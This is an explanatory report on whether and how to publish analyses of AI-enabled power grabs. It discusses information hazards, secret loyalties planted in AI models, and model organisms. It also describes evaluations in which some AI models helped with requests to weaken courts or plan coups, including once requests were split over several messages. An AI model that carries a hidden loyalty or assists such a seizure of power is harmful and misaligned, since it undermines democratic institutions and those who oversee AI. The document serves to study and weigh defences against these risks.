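# Publishing detailed analyses of AI-enabled power grabs: information hazards and how to decide what to release

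## What has been published, and what the dispute is about

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state or another powerful institution by one person or a small group with the help of artificial intelligence. There are no known cases, but since 2025 a few researchers have published analyses of how one could happen, hoping that governments and AI companies will fix the weaknesses before anyone exploits them. An analysis detailed enough to help legislators do this may also help someone plan a power grab. This is an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

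A published pathway is a public text that describes in some detail how an AI-enabled power grab could proceed. A writer can publish such an analysis in full, cut parts of it, delay it or keep it private. People who work on the subject disagree about which is right.

### Coups, loyalties and the people involved

The most familiar power grab is the military coup, in which soldiers or other members of an elite take over the government by force or the threat of force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, which the paper attributes to soldiers staying loyal to democratic institutions and expecting other soldiers to do the same.

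In an executive coup, a sitting head of state removes the checks on their office one after another, until no court or legislature can stop them. The slow part of this process is democratic backsliding. Rose Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile of the problem for people choosing a career, that the line between backsliding and an executive coup is blurry and political. A power grab can also happen inside a company, for instance if an executive escaped the board's control and took sole command of the company's AI systems.

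Power grabs have so far needed many helpers. Soldiers can refuse an order, officials can leak it and workers can strike. The main worry in the literature is that AI systems could do the helpers' work and would not refuse.

One way to arrange that is a secret loyalty: an undisclosed disposition, deliberately put into an AI model, to advance a particular actor's interests. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples of such an actor. If a company's public rules say that a model should favour the company, that bias is not a secret loyalty, because customers and regulators can see it and object. A bias that nobody intended is not one either. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was consulting Musk's stated views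 before it answered some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, although *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) uses the case to illustrate what one could look like in a deployed system.

Uplift is how much a text or tool raises an actor's chance of success. If a general's attempt to seize power would have a 2% chance of success without a report and a 2.5% chance with it, the report's uplift is half a percentage point. A report gives no uplift to a reader who already knew everything in it or who could never act on it.

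That second condition rules out most of the public. A capable actor is someone with the position and resources to attempt a power grab, and Davidson and colleagues think the most likely are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A defender is anyone who can make a power grab harder, such as a legislator, a judge, an auditor, a journalist or an employee of an AI company. The two groups overlap. Davidson and colleagues address their recommendations to AI developers and governments, which are run by the people they worry about most. They are aware of this, and ask for company security that would hold even against senior executives.

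### What researchers have put into print

Later writers take much of their vocabulary from the report by Davidson and colleagues, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. It starts from AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. The three researchers said plainly that the systems of the time were far from this. They then describe three risk factors:

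- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems replace soldiers and officials, and openly obey one leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control capabilities that nobody else can match, and perhaps that nobody else knows about.

Each factor can strengthen the others. For example, someone with exclusive access to the best AI for research would find it easier to create secret loyalties that outsiders cannot detect.

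The next section, on paths, separates coups that use military AI from conventional coups and backsliding that AI makes easier, and illustrates both with invented scenarios of a paragraph or so. The section after that, on mitigations, covers rules for how governments and companies may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and ways of spreading information and access among more people. The report gives about equal space to threats and remedies. The sections on risk factors and paths take up ten pages each, while the section on mitigations takes up fifteen and an appendix of candidate rules adds six.

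A table also links the two halves. It lists eight candidate rules and matches six of them to the path each should block, while the other two apply generally. For example, the rule that a military should develop its AI with systems from several independent suppliers is meant to prevent secret loyalties in military systems.

Hadshar's profile contains a narrative scenario about a fictional company, Apex AI, which gains more and more influence over a government council between 2029 and 2035, until its executives' preferences determine almost everything. Her reading list also includes Alex Kastner's scenario *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. Stories make an abstract danger easier to take seriously. But unlike a list of risk factors, they have an order of events, so a writer who adds realism can drift towards a plan without meaning to. Hadshar's own story is far from a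 plan, because it describes who ends up making the decisions but is vague about how they managed it.

The technical literature is newer and concentrates on secret loyalties. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* distinguishes them by how narrow a trigger sets them off and by how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do for its principal. It proposes five directions of work:

- building model organisms, that is, models with a deliberate flaw that researchers can study;
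- testing existing defences against them;
- finding out which ways of installing a loyalty are practical;
- protecting the monitoring systems themselves from tampering;
- detecting and removing a loyalty after the fact.

The third of these is research on attack for defensive purposes, and the agenda recommends standards of responsible disclosure when researchers share their models. Experiments have already begun. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first model organisms with narrow secret loyalties and cites the Forethought report as a source on the threat. Publishing a pathway therefore led to at least some defensive research in little more than a year. Nobody can say whether it also helped anyone plot a power grab, since a plotter who learned from the report would have no reason to cite it.

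Forum posts apply the general analysis to current events. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for public release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. One writer then revisited the Forethought report's discussion of hacking and asked how much closer the model brought that danger. The writer also worried that a private company was now choosing who could defend themselves with such a model. Defenders can learn from posts like this which warning has become urgent, but the posts also attach real names to a pathway that the report had kept hypothetical.

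*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from late November that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter, goes further by ranking the routes. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government. These numbers come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, so they are best read as one informed person's ranking. Even so, the ranking helps a defender with limited time decide where to look first, and it could also help a capable actor find the least hopeless route.

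Very few people produce this material. A forum post also titled *Extreme power concentration* attributes most of it to three organisations, Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI. A few dozen authors will therefore largely determine how much detail becomes public.

### The case for caution and the case for speed

Hadshar writes that work against power concentration could backfire, and gives three ways this could happen. The work could "directly give power-seeking actors ideas", by generating and publicising information on how a small group could gain great power. People who stand to gain from concentrated power might organise against the remedies. And if everybody comes to believe that everybody else is preparing to seize power, some may try to seize it first.

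She therefore recommends less adversarial language, and considers "power concentration" less provocative than "power grab". She also recommends work that a power-seeking person would find hard to misuse. She says that developing transparency measures or audits of AI models is safer in this respect than detailed threat modelling, which means working out how an attack would go. For now, she thinks most people should keep the risk in mind and leave direct work on it to those well placed to do it.

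Most of the case on the other side comes from Davidson and colleagues, who argue that mitigations must be in place by the time AI systems can first give meaningful help with a coup. Those capabilities could arrive quickly, but good rules take time to design because it is hard to write one that reliably prevents a coup without making AI systems much less useful for ordinary work. Acting early also has a political advantage. While nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power, even powerful people have an interest in making sure that nobody can, and a consensus formed now might hold later.

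This argument supports early mitigation. Using it to support publishing pathways requires a further step, part of which is easy to justify. Davidson and colleagues ask independent researchers and advocates to build consensus about the risk, which is hardly possible in private. They also expect a powerful leader to have more trouble removing a safeguard if others have argued for it convincingly. And a legislator who has never heard how an AI contract could help a leader evade the law has no reason to work on amending such a contract.

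But the argument supports some kinds of detail much better than others. In the table that matches rules to paths, a few words are enough to identify each path. A reader can understand why military AI should come from several suppliers without knowing how anyone would corrupt a single supplier. Hadshar's distinction between audits and threat modelling also has a limit, because auditors need some account of what to look for, and someone has to do threat modelling to produce it. People still disagree about how detailed that account should be and who should see it.

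The case for publishing also depends on what plotters are like. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many would be opportunists, who would act only if they had an easy chance, and that the most plausible ones start out wanting much more moderate amounts of power. Safeguards set up in advance could keep such people from ever getting that chance. But a published pathway might also give a new idea to an opportunist who had never considered the matter, whereas a determined plotter with a capable staff probably wouldn't need the suggestion.

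The two sides of this dispute overlap. Hadshar is the third author of the Forethought report and, according to an 80,000 Hours interview with her, a researcher at Forethought. Her profile warns against giving people ideas, but it also outlines several pathways and links to the report that describes them at length. These positions are consistent if an outline is safe to publish but detail beyond some point is not. The practical problem is finding that point for a particular text.

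### A draft in three parts

Suppose a researcher at a small policy institute has finished a three-part draft report on how governments buy AI systems.

Part A describes how government AI contracts in general fail to specify whose instructions prevail when a leader's orders conflict with the law. This is a vulnerability class, a type of weakness described without the target, the order of steps or the means of avoiding detection. Davidson and colleagues ask a closely related question about what an AI system should do in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about what is legal.

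Part B names a ministry and the clause in its contract that leaves the question open. An official could use this to correct the clause within weeks. But Part B also identifies a target, and that official may report to the person who would benefit from the clause.

Part C sets out a sequence of steps. The researcher wrote it because an early reader of Part A had called the danger far-fetched. This report can leave the steps unspecified because the decision depends on Part C containing a sequence, whatever the steps are. Parts B and C together bring the draft close to an operational plan, meaning a description of target, sequence, timing and concealment that is specific enough to act on.

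The researcher first has to identify whether the draft's danger lies in specific details, in the general idea, or in drawing attention to something already known. The researcher then has to establish what capable actors already know, who is likely to read the report, and what changes when AI systems are among the readers. With these facts, the researcher can estimate how much the report would help an attacker and weigh that against the benefit to defenders and the harm of staying silent. Next, the researcher decides how much detail to print, and then whether to notify people privately, delay publication, or publish openly. If the institute had also trained a secretly loyal model to prove its point, it would have to decide separately what to release from the experiment. Before acting on any of these answers, the researcher should ask who else ought to have a say, because other people may hold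 similar material and any one of them could publish it alone.

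## Sorting the hazard: details, ideas and attention

Cutting material from a draft removes some dangers but not others, so a researcher who worries that a draft is dangerous needs to know which kind it contains before looking for things to cut. Much of the vocabulary for describing these dangers comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways true information can do harm, but does not assess how common those harms are or how they compare with the benefits of openness.

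### How information helps the wrong reader

Bostrom sorts hazards by their effects, such as strengthening an enemy, and separately by how information passes from one person to another. The second scheme is more useful to someone editing a text. Of its six entries, data, idea and attention hazards matter most here.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as Bostrom's examples of the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A reader who intends harm already knows what they want to do but lacks a specific detail, and publication saves them the work of finding it. Redaction leaves them with that work, so it is the right remedy as long as they cannot easily infer the detail from context.

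An idea hazard is the risk that a general idea creates, even without details. Bostrom writes that the thought of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Merely showing that something is possible also helps developers. A government that knows a bomb has worked elsewhere, for example, knows that its own programme need not be a waste of money.

Redacting a report doesn't contain an idea hazard if the title gives the idea away. If a report called *How a software contract could put a president above the courts* had every page after the cover blacked out, readers would still get the idea, and might take the redaction as a sign that the authors think it would work. Anyone who wants to contain an idea therefore has to decide how to handle it before announcing the topic. They can show the work only to people able to fix the problem, delay publication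 until those people have fixed it, or drop the subject. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggest disclosing information in the way that puts bad actors at the greatest disadvantage compared with good ones.

A text can create an attention hazard even if it contains nothing new. Someone who wants to do harm has countless ways to do it and must work out which are worth pursuing, so a text that singles out the most promising ones shortens the search. Bostrom points out that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. The ranking of routes to extreme power by nonplus is an example, since a reader could know every route on the list and still learn from the order.

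The same sentence can be an idea hazard for one reader and an attention hazard for another who had the idea years ago but didn't act on it. Nonlinear, a project incubator that compiled a reading guide on information hazards, gives the example of people poisoning capsules of the painkiller Tylenol. This had long been feasible, but cases came all at once after the possibility got publicity. The publicity may have given some copycats the idea and merely reminded others of it.

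Publicity makes an attention hazard worse, so it helps to give an analysis a plain title, publish it in a specialist outlet without a press release, and leave out any ranking that defenders don't need. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) deliberately omits citations from one passage, on the grounds that every link to a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier for everyone to find. Without citations, however, readers cannot check the claims.

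Trying to suppress information that is already out can draw more attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a public quarrel over whether something should have been released reveals to bad actors which approaches experts fear. It is unclear how often suppression backfires, though. Nonlinear's guide repeats an observation that people keep citing the same ten or so stories of it backfiring, and that nobody hears about the attempts that succeeded.

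Bostrom's other three types come up less often in this field. A template hazard comes from a model that others imitate, such as a bad role model or a rival firm's way of organising itself. A detailed, admiring account of how a leader got rid of a parliament could serve as such a model. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about its sender. Bostrom worries that serious academics avoid topics that attract crackpots, and the study of AI coups could lose able people for the same reason. An evocation hazard comes from vivid presentation, and in this field it mainly concerns fictional scenarios.

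### The warning that reached al-Qaeda

The best-known example of an attention hazard comes from a message dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. Alan Cullison of the *Wall Street Journal* found it on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. The seller said they had been looted from Atef's office. Cullison published the wording in the *Atlantic* in 2004, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* (Pita and Gunaratna, 2009) quotes it at length.

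Zawahiri had been reading a book about germ weapons and their history. He wrote that, although such weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Americans had done this, in his account, by worrying aloud again and again that anyone could make the weapons without much trouble from ordinary materials. He may have meant only biological weapons, as Leitenberg (2005) reads the sentence in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, or chemical ones too, as Bergen reads it in *The Osama bin Laden I Know*. Bergen's reading fits the programme that followed, which included both.

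Leitenberg traces the remark to a November 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then the American defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. Pita and Gunaratna say only that this link is possible. Leitenberg considers Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated and typical of its time. Officials kept overstating how easily terrorists could make such weapons, which Leitenberg thinks "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences".

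If Leitenberg is right, Zawahiri was attracted partly by an error. Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but a false claim that something is easy can draw attention just as well. A report on power grabs that makes a coup sound easier than it is might tempt the opportunists whom Davidson and colleagues worry about, and the exaggeration would not help defenders.

The evidence that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme is weaker than Lewis and colleagues' flat statement implies. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated the group's interest to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes the programme to a longstanding ambition, and points out that al-Qaeda's leaders saw acquiring such weapons as an obligation years before the attacks of September 2001. Bin Laden had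 declared it a religious duty in 1998. Pita and Gunaratna report that the structure al-Qaeda formalised in the early 1990s included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, so the group did not need Cohen's warning to know that mass killing was possible.

These accounts are compatible with the message if the ambition was old and the warnings directed it towards biological weapons. That would be an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. Zawahiri had no obvious reason to mislead Atef in private, so the message is better evidence than a public boast. But it is one sentence about his own motives, which isn't enough to establish what al-Qaeda would have done if American officials had kept quiet.

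Lewis and colleagues describe a similar, older case, in which a ban drew attention to the weapons it prohibited. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan concluded that those powers thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them in the Second World War.

Al-Qaeda achieved very little. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri recruited a microbiologist but dropped him in 2000 after he failed to obtain a strain of anthrax that causes disease. His successor had only a bachelor's degree, and the invasion cut the work short. Leitenberg concludes that the group apparently never obtained a pathogen or began laboratory work, and rules it out as the source of the anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001. A presidential commission took a more alarming view in March 2005. It cited classified reports that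 al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an unnamed "Agent X", but it also questioned their reliability.

So attention may have influenced what al-Qaeda pursued, but it could not supply the strain, the money or the skill. This is less reassuring about power grabs, because a head of state already has an office, a staff and a budget, and the idea might be a larger share of what is missing.

### The warnings that helped found AI companies

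In the second case, the readers had their own resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to warn that AI far smarter than humans could be catastrophic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) admit that MIRI's work had some effects they now regard with "ambivalence or regret". At a conference MIRI organised, they introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of what became Google DeepMind, to their first major funder. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that Yudkowsky got many people there interested in human-level AI and was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

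The journalist Keach Hagey (2025) gives a similar account in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, which describes how Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early AI investments, helped connect Thiel with DeepMind and inspired one of DeepMind's founders.

Only some of the events that are said to have led to the AI companies were warnings about AI. An introduction to an investor, for example, is a personal favour, and editing a text would not have prevented it. The talk that is supposed to have introduced Legg to the subject took place in 2000, when, as a commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* points out, Yudkowsky did not yet believe that AI was dangerous. He was then trying to build a superintelligence himself.

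Even after Yudkowsky changed his mind, MIRI not only warned about the dangers of superintelligence but also planned to build a safe one. The post the commenter was replying to argues that this plan "predictably inspired others", including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. The commenter replies that trying to build such a system and drawing attention to its dangers were separate decisions. If the plan was the main inspiration, the lesson is about announcing a project, and people who only publish warnings need not worry about it as much.

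Altman's remark is the best evidence that the ideas themselves had an effect, but it doesn't distinguish the effect of ideas about AI's danger from that of ideas about its promise. Yudkowsky and Soares are somewhat cautious about the remark and add that, if it is true, it happened despite Yudkowsky's objection that OpenAI was a terrible idea. Their own admission deserves some weight because it is embarrassing to them, although it also makes them important to the industry's history.

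The mechanism is still worth taking seriously. To explain why superintelligence might kill everyone, a writer must first explain that it would be enormously powerful and that someone could probably build it. A reader can accept that part and reject the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares describe founders of newer AI companies who did this, speaking of vast powers that they assumed they would control and of the need to win an arms race before the wrong people did. An analysis of power grabs has the same problem, because it has to explain what a person could gain from the technology before it can explain why someone should stop them.

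The case can't show what would have happened without the warnings. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition came from neither DeepMind nor OpenAI, and it would probably have drawn money into AI whatever MIRI had said. The two companies might have started a few years later, or people with less interest in safety might have founded similar ones.

Al-Qaeda wanted to do harm but lacked the means, and it made almost no progress. The founders of the AI companies did not want to do harm, but they had talent and could raise money, and their companies went on to build some of the most capable AI systems in the world. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that attention has the largest effect on people who can already act, which includes the capable actors in a power grab.

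### Sorting the draft

The ministry's name and the contract clause in Part B of the researcher's draft are both data, and cutting them from the public version removes most of the hazard. Cutting them fails if only one ministry has bought the sort of system the draft describes, because readers will identify it anyway. If the contract is already public, the hazard is partly one of attention, because the draft saves a plotter from having to read a great many contracts to find the clause.

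Part C is also data, but it is harder to handle. Each step may already be familiar, but a plotter would benefit from how the steps were selected and ordered. Lewis and colleagues compare dangerous knowledge to a puzzle in which a piece becomes more hazardous the fewer other pieces are missing. Redacting one step of Part C would leave the puzzle nearly complete, so the whole sequence has to be removed.

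The researcher must then decide whether to mention that it existed. Announcing that the institute has worked out a complete sequence and is withholding it would pass on the idea that such a sequence exists. That might persuade the early reader who called the danger far-fetched, but it might encourage a plotter for the same reason. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) also warns that demonstrating a weakness in practice, instead of describing it in theory, may add to the hazard.

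Part A contains no data worth redacting, and the report depends on its general point about whose instructions prevail. That point is an idea hazard for readers who have never considered the matter and an attention hazard for others, though a mild one because Davidson and colleagues have already raised a closely related question in print. The researcher can still control the title, the audience and the publicity. The title *Order of precedence in government AI contracts* would reach procurement lawyers but interest almost no one else. Including a model clause that a ministry could copy would direct some of the attention to the remedy. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it did not exist, and Part A may be close to such a case.

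The usual mistake is to treat every hazard as a data hazard. Suppose the researcher cuts the ministry's name and all of Part C, and considers the draft safe. The institute's press office then calls it *The easiest way to stage an AI coup* and offers it to newspapers. The cuts remove the data hazard, but the publicity makes the attention hazard much greater than if the researcher had published Part A quietly.

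An essay that Nonlinear summarises defends the underlying view on principle, arguing for discussing possible risks openly while leaving out technical details. Its main reason is a good one: defenders need to know all the dangers in order to prepare, while an attacker needs technical knowledge of only one. The essay also holds that discussing what is already public creates no hazard, which Bostrom had expressly called a mistake. Gregory Lewis, the first author of the biotechnology paper, disagreed with the essay in a comment that Nonlinear quotes. He argued that realising something could be misused at all may be harder than working out how to do it from there, and that typical criminals or terrorists are not especially clever and could pick up ideas from others that they would not have had alone.

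Lewis had biology in mind, where even someone with a good idea still has much difficult laboratory work to do. A leader who already commands the institutions involved may have less left to do, so for power grabs the general idea deserves at least as much thought as the details. But the researcher can also be too cautious, and be so alarmed by Part C that the institute shelves Parts A and B as well.

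## Checking what capable actors already know

Authors often defend a sensitive analysis by saying that anyone dangerous already knows what is in it. Whether they are right depends on counterfactual availability, which is how likely a particular actor would have been to have the same information in time without the publication. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls nearly the same thing counterfactual possession and lists it first among the factors that determine how much a publication helps an attacker.

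When a capable actor would get the information matters as much as whether they would get it. Suppose a general would need three years to work out something they could learn from a report in an afternoon. If the general retires next year, they wouldn't have the information in time without the report, but if they have twenty years left, the report only saves them some effort.

With AI, someone may have only a short time to act. Tom Davidson, first author of the Forethought report, told 80,000 Hours that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, one project might pull so far ahead that it has no real competitor for a year. Anyone hoping to exploit that lead would need a plan before it ended, so information doesn't count as already available if they would otherwise have found it a year too late.

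### Books, insiders and hired experts

The open literature on coups is large and includes a handbook by the strategist Edward Luttwak and several public datasets. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, for example, analyses 491 attempts, of which 245 succeeded, and infers from the high success rate that plotters rarely act unless they expect to win.

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 episode of the podcast AXRP, Davidson summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh treats a military coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what everyone else does. Soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so most want to be on the winning side. While they all expect the government to survive, it survives, even if they dislike it. If they come to expect the plotters to win, a minority of the army can prevail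 even though most soldiers would have preferred the old government.

Any officer can read Singh's theory in a library, so a draft that explains it reveals almost nothing new. But the theory is about human soldiers, who worry about ending up on the losing side, and not about machines. Davidson and colleagues extended it to machines in their report, and Davidson has since explained the extension at length in interviews, so that is public too. Still, a general who studied Singh at staff college may not have come across the extension.

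Capable actors also know their own institutions. A head of government can ask to see any contract, and the head of an AI company can find out who has permission to change a model. AI companies also employ some of the world's best technical experts on AI, and Shevlane and Dafoe expect attackers with that much expertise to be the most likely to discover things for themselves. But leaders don't know everything that people in their institutions know. A minister may have signed a contract that only two government lawyers have read, and those lawyers have no reason to mention its loopholes.

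A leader who lacks expertise can hire experts, but asking them for help with a power grab reveals the intention, and they might refuse or tell a journalist. Questions vague enough to hide the purpose get less useful answers. Reading a public report doesn't carry this risk, because nobody notices one more reader. This is a reason to treat expertise as harder for a leader to hire than their budget alone would suggest.

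AI could remove that obstacle. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that if the head of an AI company secretly diverted 1% of its computing power to planning a power grab, the effort could match the work of a million very capable people. He was describing future systems, but today's weaker ones already answer questions, so a planner can get some help without confiding in another person.

### Asking an AI model

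How readily AI models answer depends on the model and on how the user asks. In March 2026, Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. The requests included designing mass surveillance, spreading disinformation and weakening courts. Hall posed them at six levels of difficulty and gave the models no special instructions. He used other AI models to score the answers from 1 to 5, counting 4 or more as resistance.

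Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of the direct requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall spread a request over several messages, DeepSeek complied every time. All five models complied almost every time when Hall asked for a routine change to software whose code made its repressive purpose obvious. In this last case, the models supplied labour more than ideas, since whoever wrote the software already had the plan.

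A larger test gave lower refusal rates, partly because its requests were milder. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 models 576 requests for help with shifting power. A third were what they call power grabbing, in which the user gains power by taking it from someone else. Their term is much broader than "power grab" as used here, and covers ordinary rivalries at work. The models refused 23.6% of the power-grabbing requests. They refused 13.8% when the loser would be an individual and 41.3% when it would be a whole society, so they gave at least some help in more than half of even the most serious cases.

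The test used single messages that named no illegal methods, and the researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A preliminary check on eight models suggested that reasoning lowers refusal rates further. Martorell and colleagues also varied whether the user was a newcomer, established or already dominant. They detected no effect among the power-grabbing requests, but across all 576 requests, models refused somewhat more often when the user was more powerful. This difference is a weak safeguard against capable actors, who are dominant by definition.

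Some developers now test for this themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an audit of about 2,600 simulated sessions. One score, based on Hall's test, measures willingness to undermine liberal democracy, including by planning a coup. Anthropic found very low susceptibility to misuse overall, but the model occasionally complied with extreme requests, such as for help with weapons. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It is also more likely to believe users who claim authorisation they cannot prove, which may matter when the user holds high office.

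These averages understate how available AI models are to a plotter, who can try several and needs only one that complies. A high refusal rate may not be much of an obstacle either. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on political requests in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* and found that the strictest were not the hardest to get round. The Chinese models they tested were also much more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country.

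The most capable actors may not face refusals at all. Anthropic says it has "helpful only" versions of its models without safeguards, and the head of an AI company could presumably access such a version. Hall concedes in the newsletter Free Systems that a company's chief executive or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails.

But a compliant model might offer little beyond what is in an undergraduate textbook. Hall and Martorell and colleagues measured whether models refused, not whether their help would have improved anyone's chances of seizing power. And someone who has never thought of AI as a route to power may never ask a model about it.

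### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons, ran an experiment to find out how much of a barrier secrecy was. It tested whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about such weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) describes how the laboratory ran the experiment. The "Nth country" was whichever state might build a bomb next.

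David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates, began work half-time in May 1964. Robert Selden joined full-time in March 1965, knowing nothing about explosives except that TNT was the name of one. The three had to record their sources and avoid all classified information. They could ask a committee of senior staff for calculations and for the results of imaginary tests, but they had to ask in writing and specify exactly what they wanted. They also had to assume that they could make any material into any shape.

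The laboratory had planned for one year, but the physicists took two and a half and put in about three person-years of work. They kept underestimating the time remaining, and wrote that they would have submitted a cruder design had they known. They considered their final design credible without a test. Two laboratory physicists who reviewed it were less certain of its predicted power than the designers were, and Frank's conclusions are blacked out in the declassified report. A later report by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory mentions that Selden went on to work with its bomb designers, so the laboratory evidently valued the team's ability.

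If the designers were right, secrecy could not stop a patient government with a few good physicists from designing a bomb. But the experiment doesn't show that such a government could have built one. Frank treats producing the nuclear material as a separate problem, and the rules assumed away the difficulty of manufacturing the parts. The committee also stood in for the teams a real country would have needed to run experiments.

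Even for knowledge alone, the result depends on the deadline. Every fact was in a library, so a government planning ten years ahead could treat the design as available, but a leader who needed it within a year could not.

The designers named two advantages they had over the scientists who built the first bombs: the large technical literature published since 1945 and the knowledge that a bomb could be built. Someone plotting an AI-enabled power grab has a growing literature to draw on but no proof that one can succeed. A confident, well-argued account of a pathway to one could partly substitute for that proof.

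### Why putting known facts together matters

Collecting scattered facts and checking that they fit together is itself a contribution, which is the best reply to the claim that capable actors already know the material. The three physicists needed three person-years to turn public facts into a design. Anyone given the finished design would have saved that time.

The laboratory allowed the physicists to use only unclassified information, but they had to classify their notebooks and anything they deduced. American atomic energy law required them to protect their conclusions even though these came from public information.

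Checking also adds value. Frank thought the team suffered because it couldn't explain and defend its ideas to equally talented colleagues with different backgrounds. The physicists found that writing their report improved their understanding. A policy institute's draft goes through the same process, and colleagues point out which steps wouldn't work. This makes the report more useful to legislators and, for the same reasons, to a plotter.

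A reader also learns more from a claim when its author is in a position to know whether it is true. The physicists kept a list of possible leaks, such as casual remarks by laboratory staff, and noted that none would have counted as a leak if it had come from someone they knew to be ignorant of weapon design. Similarly, a plotter can ignore an anonymous commenter's speculation about AI and coups but may take the same speculation seriously when an expert institute publishes it.

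Capable actors tend to know different halves of the subject. A general may understand coups but not AI, while the head of an AI company may understand the models but never have considered how soldiers decide whom to obey. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it themselves. Both the general and the company head could be in that zone for an analysis that connects AI with the study of coups, even though each would find half of it obvious.

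AI models weaken part of this argument. They are good at collecting scattered facts, and a plotter who uses one may need hours where the physicists needed years. As models improve, a published compilation will save a plotter less and less time. But the plotter still has to think of asking and judge whether the result is right. The most lasting effect of publishing an analysis of power grabs may therefore be that it gives some people the idea of using AI to seize power.

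### Checking a draft claim by claim

An author can test "they know it already" on each claim in a draft:

1. **Name an actor and a deadline.** "A head of government who faces an election in eighteen months" is specific enough to reason about, while "bad actors" is not.
2. **Go through the four sources.** For scholarship, inside knowledge, hired experts and AI models, estimate how long this actor would need to get the claim and who else would find out.
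3. **Ask what would make them look.** If the only plausible prompt is the draft itself, the claim is not available to them in any useful sense.
4. **Repeat the check for the claims in combination.** A paragraph can be new even if every sentence in it is old.

To check what an actor could already learn from AI models, the author can have a colleague who hasn't read the draft ask the models the questions the actor might ask. Authors are bad at doing this themselves because they know the answer and will phrase the question to get it. A refusal from one model proves little, since another may comply.

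Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard the popular argument that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every author reasoned this way, all of them would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise authors to choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. They also reject the excuse that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. This rule seems too strict if it means ignoring what is already in print, because withholding a paper doesn't remove information that is already public. But it is a useful warning, since ten papers that each add one harmless piece can together supply most of a plan.

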